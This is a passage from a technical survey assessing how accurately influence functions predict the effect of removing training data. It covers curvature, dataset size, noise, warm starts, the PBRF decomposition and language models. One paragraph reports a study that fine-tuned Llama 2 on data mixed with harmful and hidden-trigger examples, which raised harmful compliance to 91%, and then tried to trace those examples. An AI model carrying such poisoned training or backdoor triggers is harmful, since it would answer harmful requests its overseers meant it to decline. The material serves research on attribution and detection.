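Even a p-value above 0.5 does not prove that size has no effect. The size of effect the replication could detect depends on how much the correlation varies between runs. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.3. The difference between two averages of 50 runs then has a standard error of 0.06, so the replication would almost certainly detect a drop of 0.26, which Basu and colleagues found with width, but would probably miss a drop of 0.1. It is therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect of size on last-layer estimates, but weak evidence against a small one. A confidence interval for the change in correlation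 would have been more informative than the p-value.

An analysis of variance also ignores the order of the groups, so it can miss a gradual decline that a regression on depth or width would detect. Neither research team compared eigenvalue and accuracy across individual runs. Epifano and colleagues had 50 runs of each network, each with its own largest eigenvalue and correlation. Comparing the two across those runs would have tested the link with depth and width held fixed.

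Their other arguments against the link are weaker. They point out that Koh and Liang got good estimates from a network whose Hessian had negative eigenvalues. That result concerns the sign of the curvature, so it has no bearing on whether a very large positive eigenvalue reduces accuracy. They also cite earlier work to claim that the largest eigenvalue does not grow with width, though they themselves report that it did.

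### A decisive experiment

A better experiment would keep the architecture fixed and change the largest eigenvalue through the step size $\eta$. Under gradient descent on the full dataset, the largest eigenvalue often settles near $2/\eta$, so training the same network with step sizes of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 might give largest eigenvalues near 200, 100 and 50. Squared error would be a safer loss than cross-entropy, whose curvature drops as the network becomes confident. If accuracy fell as the largest eigenvalue rose, the experimenter would still have to check that the small eigenvalues had not changed too, since a different step size can lead to a different minimum.

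A companion experiment would use weight decay to change the small eigenvalues and compare networks whose largest eigenvalues are about the same. If small eigenvalues are the real problem, the accuracy of influence functions should differ between these networks and stay roughly constant in the step-size experiment.

One control would be to rescale a trained ReLU network, for example by multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten. This can greatly change the largest eigenvalue but does not change the exact undamped influence scores (if the Hessian is invertible), so any change in measured accuracy would have to come from the damping, the solver or the retraining.

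Several other things would have to stay fixed:

- The influence formula and the retraining should cover the same layers, and the reported eigenvalue should come from the matrix that the formula inverts.
- Every network should face the same removed examples and the same test examples. There should be more than one test example, because Basu and colleagues found that accuracy varied a lot with the choice.
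- The inverse should be exact, because a larger eigenvalue can make a stochastic solver with fixed settings less accurate.
- Retraining should continue until the parameters stop moving, with enough repeats to average out the noise.

All of this would take little compute on Iris. The main result would be the slope of accuracy against the largest eigenvalue across many runs of one architecture, with a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out an effect that matters in practice.

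### Later studies

No later study seems to have run this experiment or related the largest Hessian eigenvalue to the accuracy of influence functions across a range of networks. Klochkov and Liu came close by examining both for two ResNets, but comparing two networks of different sizes cannot separate the effect of curvature from that of architecture.

*Better Hessians Matter* supports Basu and colleagues' findings on depth but not on width. Its networks classified 1,797 small images of handwritten digits, and it measured the accuracy of influence functions with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Each setting required about 5,000 retrained networks, with 50 random seeds for each of 100 subsets containing half the data. The LDS fell as the depth rose from one layer to four and then eight, even with the exact Hessian. Raising the width from 32 to 128 units in a network with one hidden layer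 changed the LDS much less.

The study retrained enough networks that a lack of repetition cannot explain the decline in accuracy with depth. But it does not show that curvature caused the decline, because it relates accuracy to errors in the approximate Hessians and not to the largest eigenvalue. The deeper networks may also have been further from convergence, since all the networks in the depth comparison trained for 100 passes through the data. Zhang and Zhang's good estimates for very wide networks came from their kernel formula and not the standard one, so they show only that width need not make the effect of removing training data harder to predict.

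Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* that even a perfect estimate of the parameter change gives a bad prediction if the loss on held-out validation data curves sharply around the trained parameters. To flatten the loss, they tuned an image classifier on the validation data with a method that looks for parameters surrounded by low loss in every direction. They then used influence scores to find mislabelled training images.

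The standard influence formula got worse as tuning went on. After tuning, it gave a randomly chosen mislabelled image a more harmful score than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one only 41.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For ordinarily trained networks, the figure was about 66%.

But tuning on the validation data changes more than flatness. It moves the parameters away from the minimum of the training loss, where the influence formula applies. It also shrinks the validation gradient, which is a factor in the standard score, and the scores of correctly labelled images did shrink toward zero. When Ye and colleagues replaced this first-order term with a second-order one and kept the same estimate of the parameter change, the detection figure rose from 41.5% to 95.9%.

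Finding mislabelled images is also a different task from predicting the result of retraining. Ye and colleagues' complete formula reached 96.5%, but its scores are always positive, so their sign cannot show whether removing an image would raise or lower the loss.

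## Accuracy in deeper networks and on larger datasets

Basu et al. and Epifano et al. disagree about the Iris networks, but both found that influence estimates get worse in large image classifiers. Part of that decline may come from noise in the ground truth. Removing one image from a large dataset changes a network so little that the randomness of retraining can hide the effect, in which case even a perfect estimate would score badly.

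### From a small convolutional network to ResNet-50

Basu and colleagues began with Koh and Liang's small convolutional network, again trained on a tenth of MNIST. With weight decay, the estimates correlated well with the results of retraining. Over eight test images with losses from fairly low to very high, the Pearson correlation was 0.91 and the Spearman correlation was 0.78.

The results depended heavily on which test and training images were chosen. For single test images, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 over the 100 training images with the highest influence scores. The correlations were much lower for training images at the 30th percentile of the scores. Without weight decay, the estimates were poor for every test image, and they began to get worse again when the decay strength exceeded 0.01.

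They then moved to larger networks, trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. For each network they removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time and retrained from a warm start, for 6% of the original number of steps. These are the Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no decay |
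|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the influence estimates are less accurate for the large networks than for the small ones on both datasets. With only 40 removed images, a correlation below about 0.31 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. There is therefore no clear evidence that the estimates for the three largest networks on MNIST predict the ranking at all.

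Contrary to the general pattern, influence estimates for VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were more accurate without weight decay. Basu and colleagues used a decay strength of 0.001 throughout and suggest that each architecture may need its own. The differences could also be due to chance. If we treat the 40 images as independent draws, a gap as large as the one for ResNet-18 would arise by chance about one time in twelve, and the gaps for the two VGG networks much more often. LeNet's gap in the other direction, 0.69 with weight decay against 0.09 without, is too large to attribute to chance. So weight decay clearly helps in the small networks, but the evidence that it hurts in some larger ones is weak.

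It is also odd that the estimates are better on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset. Basu and colleagues attribute this to networks being less over-parameterized on CIFAR-10. But the networks are about the same size and CIFAR-10 has fewer training images (50,000 against 60,000), so by a simple count they are not less over-parameterized. Another explanation is that a large network classifies nearly all of MNIST with high confidence, which makes both the gradients and the effects of removing an image tiny.

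Small gradients may also explain why the accuracy of influence estimates depends so much on the test image. For a test image with the median loss, the correlation on CIFAR-10 dropped from 0.69 to 0.46 for LeNet and from 0.36 to 0.09 for ResNet-50, but stayed at 0.63 for VGG13. If the network already predicts a test image well, removing a training image hardly changes the test image's loss, so there is little change to predict.

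On CIFAR-100, influence estimates for a ResNet-18 trained with weight decay were poor for nearly every test image and initialization. Over several test images, the Pearson correlation was 0.15 and the Spearman correlation was 0.11.

Epifano and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13, repeating each one ten times. Only the small network on MNIST gave a significant Spearman correlation. A Bayesian version, which had done best on Iris, was no better than the other large models. On CIFAR-10, these results differ from those of Basu and colleagues, who found correlations of 0.69 for LeNet and 0.63 for VGG13, although Epifano and colleagues describe the two sets of results as agreeing. The difference may be due to Epifano and colleagues using gradients from the last layer only, which leaves out most of a deep network's response to a removed image.

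### ImageNet

Basu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet and picked two test images at random, a kit fox and a Gila monster. For each, they removed the 50 training images with the highest influence scores one at a time and retrained for two epochs (passes through the data), about 5% of the original training time. The correlations between the scores and the effects of retraining were all below 0.15. Many of the images with high scores for the kit fox do show similar animals, such as red wolves and dingoes, so influence scores can look sensible even when they don't predict the effects of retraining.

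They suspected that the network had not converged, so they trained it for two more epochs on all the data. Its accuracy barely changed, but one test loss fell by 0.679 and the other rose by 0.066. The large fall must belong to the kit fox, whose loss had been 2.634, because the Gila monster's loss had been only 0.081. Removing one image in 1.2 million is unlikely to change a loss by anywhere near that much.

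This drift harms the correlation only if it differs between retraining runs. If every run lowered the kit fox's loss by the same 0.679, the correlation would not change, as Koh and Liang argued for their own unconverged network. Basu and colleagues report that the retraining results varied a lot, but a cleaner test would have been to repeat the two extra epochs several times without removing any training examples, and compare the spread in results with the effects of removal.

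Their other check on convergence is hard to interpret. They averaged the length of the gradient over batches of 128 images and got 20.18, compared with 15.89 for a standard pretrained ResNet-50. This average would be above zero even at an exact minimum, because the gradients of single batches differ from one another.

### More parameters and more examples

Larger experiments usually have larger networks and larger datasets, and each can lower measured accuracy in a different way. A network with more parameters per training example has more flat directions, along which the influence formula is unreliable. A larger dataset gives each example less weight, so the effect of removing it is harder to detect. As Epifano and colleagues point out, that weight is 1/150 on Iris and 1/60,000 on MNIST.

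The results with weight decay from Basu and colleagues separate the two effects to some extent:

| Network | Dataset | Parameters per example | Weight of one example | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.7 | 1/60,000 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-18 | MNIST | About 190 | 1/60,000 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | About 220 | 1/50,000 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | About 220 | 1/50,000 | 0.11 |
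| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | About 20 | 1/1,200,000 | Below 0.15 |

Flat directions could explain why ResNet-18 did worse than LeNet on MNIST. A smaller weight per example cannot, because both networks were trained on the same number of images. Each MNIST image adds at most nine directions to the Gauss-Newton matrix, so 60,000 images add at most 540,000. ResNet-18 has 11 million parameters, so at least 95% of its directions have no Gauss-Newton curvature except what weight decay adds. LeNet has only 44,000 parameters, so this limit does not require it to have any flat directions. But ResNet-18 is also much deeper, and *Better Hessians Matter* found that accuracy falls with depth even in far smaller networks.

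On ImageNet, by contrast, there are 1,000 classes, so each image can add curvature in up to 999 directions, or about 1.2 billion across the dataset. ResNet-50 has 25.5 million parameters, so the number of parameters alone doesn't force any direction to be flat (though redundant data and symmetries still can). Each image has a twentieth of the weight it has on MNIST, so noise is a more likely main cause of the low correlations.

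Neither effect accounts for the difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have the same number of images. The comparison is rough because the CIFAR-10 figure comes from a single high-loss test image and the CIFAR-100 figure from several, and the decay strengths also differed.

### Noise in leave-one-out retraining

The correction for seed noise that Vary and colleagues derived for the LDS also applies to single examples. Let $\lambda$ now be the variance of the noise in one retraining run divided by the variance of the true effects across the removed examples. With $k$ runs per example, even a perfect estimate has a Pearson correlation of only $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/k}$.

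Suppose $\lambda=1$ on a dataset of 150 examples. A perfect estimate scores 0.71 with one run per example. On a dataset of 60,000 examples, the effects are 400 times smaller. If the noise stays the same, the perfect estimate scores 0.0025, and getting back to 0.71 would take 160,000 runs per example. Real experiments on MNIST do much better because the experimenters choose influential training images and a test image with a high loss. Warm starts can also reduce the noise, since every run begins from the same parameters.

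In theory, the first-order formula becomes more accurate for single examples as the dataset grows, because the linearization error shrinks faster than the effect itself. The effect does become harder to measure by retraining. Epifano and colleagues suggest that, because the weights are small, a first-order approximation may not be precise enough to predict the resulting changes, and that large datasets call for higher-order terms or groups. Groups do help, but for single examples the higher-order terms should matter less as the dataset grows.

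Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out as noisy, not broken. In their view, training on a dataset produces a distribution of models, because the initialization and the order of the batches are random. Removing an example shifts this distribution slightly. An attribution method should predict that shift, and comparing two individual runs cannot reveal it.

They tested this with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from eight measurements. They retrained it with one example left out at a time and compared its output on one query with the prediction. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs, but it rose as they averaged over more random seeds and approached 0.9 with hundreds of seeds. The original and retrained models used independent seeds, so the result didn't depend on the models following similar paths through training.

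The predictions in that test came from unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through every step of a training run, rather than from the influence formula. In a separate test on the same dataset, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the two methods agree closely late in training, with a correlation of about 0.9, so the result probably also holds for influence functions on this problem. However, the network and dataset are tiny, and averaging over hundreds of runs for each removed example is infeasible for ImageNet.

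The mean prediction across training runs can also hide an effect. In a one-dimensional regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal changed the mean only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. Ranking examples by the change in the mean alone would have put another example first.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, also treat the trained model as a random draw, but they reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They found that noise from initialization and batches often overshadows the influence of a single training example. Pairs of training and test examples with a consistent influence across runs are rare, and they advise trusting attribution only for those pairs. The two conclusions are compatible. Averaging can recover an example's mean effect over many possible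 models, but that effect may be much smaller than the variation between runs, which is a problem for someone who wants to explain one prediction of one deployed model.

### Objections to warm starts and rank correlation

Epifano and colleagues argue that the methods for checking influence functions, including warm-start retraining, may be flawed rather than the functions themselves. They plotted the loss on the test example during retraining. It settled smoothly for a small network trained on Iris but jumped sharply for a network with 128 hidden units trained on MNIST. They take the jumps as a sign that the network has left its original minimum, in which case a local approximation could not predict where it ends up.

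The jumps are weak evidence for this. The parameters can oscillate within a steep valley of the loss without leaving it, and the loss on one test image is not enough to locate them. Retraining without removing any examples would show whether the jumps are related to the removed example.

Basu and colleagues defended warm starts by comparing them with retraining from scratch. The two methods produced close final parameters, and the influence estimates correlated about equally well with both. But two solutions can be close and still differ by more than the effect of removing one image, so closeness alone does not make either a good ground truth.

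Epifano and colleagues conclude that Spearman correlation can also be misleading. They compare two networks, each with a correlation of about 0.85 between the estimated and measured changes. The estimates for the Iris network follow the measured changes apart from a difference in scale, but many of those for the MNIST network are far off.

Rank correlation is a suitable measure for someone who wants to find the most influential examples and has time to inspect a few, but not for someone who needs to know how much a loss will change. Epifano and colleagues also report only the absolute value of the correlation in this comparison, so a perfectly reversed ranking would score as well as a correct one.

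Estimates can also have a high Spearman correlation with the measured changes just because their signs are right. Suppose that removing 20 of 40 examples raises the test loss and removing the other 20 lowers it. If the estimates all have the right sign but order the examples within each half at random, the Spearman correlation is still about 0.75 on average. Calculating the correlation separately for the positive and negative estimates would reveal this. The slope of measured against estimated changes would show whether the estimates are too large or too small overall.

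### Removing groups of examples

Removing many examples at once, which Basu and colleagues recommend for large models, increases the effect without increasing the noise. If the effects of the removed examples are unrelated, their sum typically grows with the square root of the group's size, so removing random groups of 100 raises the ratio of effect to noise as much as averaging 100 times as many runs. If all 100 examples have the same effect, it raises the ratio as much as averaging 10,000 times as many.

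Removing a larger group also increases the linearization error. If the effect is proportional to the fraction of the data removed, this error grows roughly as the square of that fraction, while the noise stays the same. As the group grows, the error relative to the effect therefore shifts from mostly noise to mostly linearization error. An intermediate group size is best, and the exact size depends on how many runs the evaluator can do.

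The best evidence that the formula remains useful when many examples are removed still comes from the logistic regression experiments of Koh and colleagues. The estimates ranked groups well but underestimated many effects. The researchers made the test hard by using groups of similar examples, such as clusters of images or examples with large influence on the same test point.

They also tried groups that arise naturally. In a dataset about chemicals and diseases, each group contained the examples labelled by one automatic rule, and the Spearman correlation between estimated and actual effects on the test loss was 1. In a dataset of sentence pairs, each group contained one crowdworker's examples, and the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre.

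All these models are convex, so retraining always leads to the same solution and adds no noise that could hide a group's effect. Koh and colleagues left open whether the results hold for neural networks. In preliminary tests by Basu and colleagues, estimates on Iris were good for small groups but not for larger ones. For ResNet-18, the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100, depending on group size. Using larger groups did not make these estimates accurate, which suggests that noise was not the only source of error.

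The LDS combines group removal with averaging over seeds. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that it therefore already measures the mean effect over training runs, not the effect in a single run.

### Language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known negative result on language models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, and checked whether influence scores picked out the training examples they expected to matter. They did not measure agreement with leave-one-out retraining. In one task, they mixed harmful examples into harmless data and used the scores to look for the source of a harmful answer.

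When harmful and harmless examples were equal in number, the example with the highest influence score for Llama 2 was harmful at least 92% of the time. When only 8% of the examples were harmful, this fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%, depending on the approximation of the inverse Hessian. Random picking would have given 8%. A much simpler method, which looks for training examples with similar internal representations, was right 98% of the time. It also did better than influence scores at finding examples of the same class or with the same hidden trigger phrase.

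The harmful examples mattered as a group. Fine-tuning on them raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 answered from 0.24% to 91%, while fine-tuning on harmless data left it below 1%. The low scores are therefore a failure for finding such data, but they don't establish that the estimates disagree with leave-one-out retraining. When a dataset contains 20 similar harmful examples, removing one may change very little because the other 19 remain.

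The study offers three explanations. The first is that the Hessian has low rank, which makes its approximate inverse close to a multiple of the identity matrix and reduces the scores to dot products of gradients. Scores computed with and without the Hessian were often similar, but low rank is not enough to cause this. Gradients tend to be largest along the few directions with large eigenvalues, and there the inverse differs greatly from that multiple of the identity unless the damping exceeds those eigenvalues. The second explanation is that fine-tuning may not have converged, which fits the finding that influence rankings were unstable from one checkpoint to the next.

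The third explanation is that changes in the parameters don't reflect changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data both moved the parameters by a distance of about 0.13, but the resulting behavior was completely different. An influence score on a test loss depends on the direction of the parameter change as well as its length, because it multiplies the change by the test gradient. Two changes of equal length can therefore have very different scores, so this result would only be an objection to a method that used distance alone.

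Similarity also differs from influence. In their work on LoRIF, Li and colleagues (a different team) compared attribution methods on OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it for one extra step on the examples that each method ranked highest and measured how much more probable the target answer became. Representation similarity scored only 0.14 on this test, against 0.55 for the influence method of Choe and colleagues and 0.99 for LoRIF, even though a language model rated the examples it found as more relevant than those found by Choe and colleagues' method. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by retraining GPT-2 models without the relevant data, to check that a model had learned a property from it.

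Li and colleagues also ran a direct leave-one-out test on GPT-2. They took 1,024 text sequences and chose 50 of them at random before computing any scores. They then trained the model once on all the data and once without each of the 50, and repeated this for 50 seeds, which made 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared the same initialization and the same batches, apart from the missing sequence, so subtracting one run from another should cancel much of the noise.

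Averaged over 487 test passages, the Spearman correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for the method of Choe and colleagues. Both correlations are clearly above zero, and selecting only examples with large scores can't explain them. They are also well below 1, even with a small dataset and 50 runs per removal. Both methods compress the gradients and approximate the Hessian, but without an estimate of the remaining noise, it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from errors in the influence estimates.

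In a larger test, Li and colleagues removed whole groups from a corpus of 232,585 passages. For each of ten test passages they removed the training passages with the highest or lowest LoRIF scores, retrained with three seeds and measured the change in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Passages removed | Change after removing the highest scores | Change after removing the lowest scores |
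|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

The direction was right in every case. Removing a quarter of the data also shortens training, because the number of epochs was fixed, but this affects both columns equally and so can't explain the difference between them. The scores therefore contain information about the effect of large groups. Testing only the extremes of the ranking can't establish how accurate the order is in between. That requires random subsets. Heo and colleagues run both kinds of test on GPT-2. They use 100 random halves of the training data to compute the LDS, and they also retrain after removing the highest-ranked passages.

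## Why retraining and influence estimates disagree

Retraining differs from the influence formula in several ways, so it is unclear from a low correlation between their results which difference is responsible. Bae and colleagues separated the differences with a chain of six procedures that starts with retraining from scratch, ends with the influence estimate, and changes one thing at each step. Most of the disagreement came from the first three steps, which change the problem being solved, and little came from the last two, which only approximate its solution.

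### Five steps from retraining to the influence formula

In the table, $\theta_0$ is the initialization, $\hat\theta$ is the point where training stopped, $z$ is the removed example and $\delta$ is the damping. $B(\theta)$ is a penalty for changing the model's predictions, which the next subsection defines.

| Procedure | What it minimizes | Start | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
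| Cold start | $R(\theta)-\frac1nL(z,\theta)$ | $\theta_0$ | |
| Warm start | The same | $\hat\theta$ | Warm-start gap |
| Damped warm start | $R(\theta)-\frac1nL(z,\theta)+\frac\delta2\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$ | $\hat\theta$ | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | $B(\theta)-\frac1nL(z,\theta)+\frac\delta2\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$ | $\hat\theta$ | Non-convergence gap |
| Linearized PBRF | $\frac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top G(\theta-\hat\theta)-\frac1n\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^\top\theta+\frac\delta2\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$ | $\hat\theta$ | Linearization error |
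| Influence estimate | The same, with an approximate solver | | Solver error |

The warm-start gap arises when the loss has more than one minimum, which breaks the assumption of a unique solution. This can happen even when the loss is convex, if it is flat in some direction. For example, suppose a model's two parameters, $a$ and $b$, are its predictions for two training examples, both with target 1. Gradient descent from $(0,0)$ ends at $(1,1)$. Removing the second example makes the loss flat along $b$, so a cold start from $(0,0)$ ends at $(1,0)$, while a warm start from $(1,1)$ stays where it is. Deep networks have many flat directions as well as separate valleys.

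The proximity gap comes from damping, which penalizes changes to the parameters and is necessary when a non-convex loss has zero or negative curvature. Bae and colleagues point out that, for quadratic losses, stopping training early has a similar effect, so the damped objective roughly describes a short retraining run. They also found that damping explained why Koh and Liang had reported that the LiSSA solver was more accurate than the conjugate gradient method, since Koh and Liang's software used a different damping strength for each.

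The non-convergence gap appears when the training gradient is not zero at $\hat\theta$, which can happen even with a convex loss. For example, the model from the first section is a single number $\theta$ trained on the values 1, 2, 3 and 6. If we stop training at $\theta=2$ instead of the mean, 3, then remove the 6 and continue training, $\theta$ stays at 2, the mean of the other three values. Continued training on all four values would have raised $\theta$ to 3, so removing the 6 lowered the result by 1. Comparing $\theta$ before and after the removal doesn't show this influence, because the decrease cancels the increase from continued training.

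The linearization error comes from treating a finite removal as infinitesimal, and it depends on the second-order terms discussed earlier. The solver error comes from inverting the matrix only approximately. Both errors can occur with a convex loss, though a wide spread of eigenvalues makes the matrix harder to invert accurately.

### The proximal Bregman response function

To take training progress out of the comparison, Bae and colleagues replaced the training loss with a penalty that $\hat\theta$ already minimizes. They call the result the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF):

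$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nD_i\bigl(f(\theta,x_i),\hat y_i\bigr)-\frac1nL(z,\theta)+\frac\delta2\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $f(\theta,x_i)$ is the network's output for training example $i$, and $\hat y_i$ is its output at $\hat\theta$. The first term is the penalty $B(\theta)$, which keeps the outputs on the training data, including the output for $z$, close to their values at $\hat\theta$. The second term raises the loss on $z$ to undo what the network learned from it. The third term is the damping penalty.

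$D_i$ is a Bregman divergence. If $\ell_i(y)$ is the loss on example $i$ when the output is $y$, then

$$D_i(y,\hat y)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(\hat y)-\nabla\ell_i(\hat y)^\top(y-\hat y),$$

which is the height of the loss above its tangent at the old output. The usual losses are convex in the output, so this height is never negative, and it is zero if the output hasn't changed. For the squared error $\tfrac12(y-t)^2$ with target $t$, it is $\tfrac12(y-\hat y)^2$, whatever the target. For cross-entropy, minimizing it amounts to training the network on its own old predictions instead of the labels.

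In the example that stopped at $\theta=2$, the PBRF without damping solves $(\theta-2)-\tfrac14(\theta-6)=0$.

| Method | Result | Estimated effect of removing 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | 2 | 0 |
| Difference between continued training with and without 6 | 3 and 2 | −1 |
| PBRF | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| Influence formula | 1 | −1 |

The PBRF overstates the effect because the loss on 6 has a steeper gradient at 2 than at 3, where training would have ended. The influence formula leaves out a quarter of the PBRF's effect, a fraction equal to the leverage of 6, and this happens to make it exactly right here. If training had converged to 3, the PBRF would have given 2, the same as retraining.

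The Hessian of the training loss is the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ plus a residual, which multiplies the network's second derivatives by the slope of the loss with respect to the output. For the PBRF, the corresponding residual is zero at $\hat\theta$ because $D_i$ has zero slope at the old output. $G$ is therefore the exact Hessian of $B$ at $\hat\theta$, as Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) show in *Groups Don't Move as One*. *Steering by Influence* uses this fact to justify damped Gauss-Newton estimates for networks that have not converged.

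With any positive damping, the PBRF objective before the removal has a strict minimum at $\hat\theta$, even if the training loss has negative curvature there. The derivative requires no other convexity in the parameters. The objective can still be non-convex elsewhere, and Choi and colleagues note that it may not have a unique minimum after a finite removal.

### Gaps measured in trained networks

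Bae and colleagues trained each model, picked 20 training examples at random, and ran all six procedures for each example. The warm-start runs and the three penalized versions lasted half as many epochs as the original training, and the cold start lasted one and a half times as many, so that total training time matched. They measured each gap as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data. The models ranged from logistic regression to a two-layer transformer trained on newspaper text (the Penn Treebank).

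| Model | Data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Cancer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multilayer perceptron | FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder | MNIST | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| AlexNet | MNIST | 13.40 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-20 | MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
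| Transformer | Penn Treebank | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

The sizes can be compared only within a row, because the models have different kinds of output. The multilayer perceptron here is a fully connected network with two hidden layers. The transformer trained for only ten epochs because it soon overfitted, and its largest gap came from non-convergence.

The small numbers in the last two columns are weaker evidence than they look, because removing one example hardly changes the PBRF's solution. Even a formula that always predicted no change could be close to it. Correlation is a better test, because a high correlation requires the estimates to track differences between examples.

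The Pearson correlation between influence estimates and retraining was 0.999 for logistic regression and 0.032 for a multilayer perceptron, but the perceptron's estimates had a correlation of 0.974 with the PBRF. The next table gives the Pearson correlation, followed by the Spearman correlation, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

| Network | PBRF | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
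| Multilayer perceptron | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.22, 0.35 | −0.55, 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93, 0.52 | 0.32, 0.25 | −0.19, 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.58 | −0.16, −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98, 0.77 | −0.28, −0.51 | 0.45, −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81, 0.76 | 0.02, 0.09 | 0.09, −0.06 |

If each correlation comes from 20 removals, a value between about −0.44 and 0.44 is not significantly different from zero. Most of the correlations with retraining fall in this range. The estimates agree far better with the PBRF, but not perfectly. LeNet has a Pearson correlation of 0.93 but a Spearman correlation of 0.52, which suggests that the estimates got a few large effects right and ordered the rest poorly.

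Bae and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment with the full Hessian instead of the Gauss-Newton matrix. On four datasets, the perceptrons' influence estimates still had Pearson correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 with the PBRF but still predicted retraining poorly. The residual, the only source of negative eigenvalues, therefore does not explain the poor match with retraining in these networks.

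### A control for longer training

In the appendix, Bae and colleagues report a simpler fix that needs no Bregman penalty. They continued training twice, once with all the data and once without the example, and used the difference between the two sets of parameters as the effect of removal. These are the Pearson correlations with influence estimates from the full Hessian:

| Dataset | Warm start | Difference between two runs | PBRF |
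|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The second column comes from ordinary training on the original loss. For these small networks, much of the apparent disagreement arose because the usual comparison was between networks trained for different lengths of time, which hid the information that influence estimates did contain about retraining.

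It is less clear why the control helped so much. If extra training shifts a test example's loss by the same amount whichever training example is removed, as Koh and Liang argued, the shift cannot lower a correlation computed for that test example alone. The correlations may instead mix several test examples, each with its own shift. Or the two runs may have shared some random variation, which subtracting one from the other would remove.

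### Width, depth and training settings

To find out what makes the gaps grow, Bae and colleagues varied one perceptron trained on a tenth of MNIST.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Wider layers, from 16 to 8,192 units | Linearization error fell |
| More layers, from 1 to 15 | No strong effect on any part |
| Longer training, from 100 to 9,000 epochs | Non-convergence gap fell |
| Stronger weight decay | All five parts fell |
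| Stronger damping | Linearization and solver errors fell, proximity gap grew |
| More examples removed | Linearization error rose sharply, warm-start gap also grew |

The result for width fits the theory that very wide networks behave almost linearly. Zhang and Zhang proved that the influence formula can miss most of the effect of a removal in such networks, but they measured the error relative to the true effect, whereas Bae and colleagues measured an absolute distance from the PBRF. Both results can hold if the network fits its training data so well that every estimated effect is tiny.

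Basu and colleagues found that influence estimates were less accurate in deeper networks and suspected that higher curvature was making the first-order approximation fail. If so, the linearization error should grow with depth, but Bae and colleagues found no clear increase, and the error was close to zero in every model except the transformer. This is evidence against the curvature explanation, but not a direct test of it, because Bae and colleagues did not report the largest eigenvalue and measured the error around the damped PBRF. They also measured the size of each gap instead of a correlation with retraining, so accuracy could still fall with depth for another reason.

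### How long a predicted effect lasts

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) reached a different diagnosis in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*. They examined five assumptions behind influence methods and concluded that only one is a serious obstacle.

| Assumption | Their conclusion |
|---|---|
| The loss is convex | An invertible Hessian is enough |
| The Hessian is invertible | If not, hold the parameters fixed along the flat directions |
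| The path of training doesn't matter | It does, but a formula can follow the path |
| The effects of separate training steps simply add up | They don't, because each step changes the later ones |
| The parameter change stays proportional to the change in weight | This fails as training continues |

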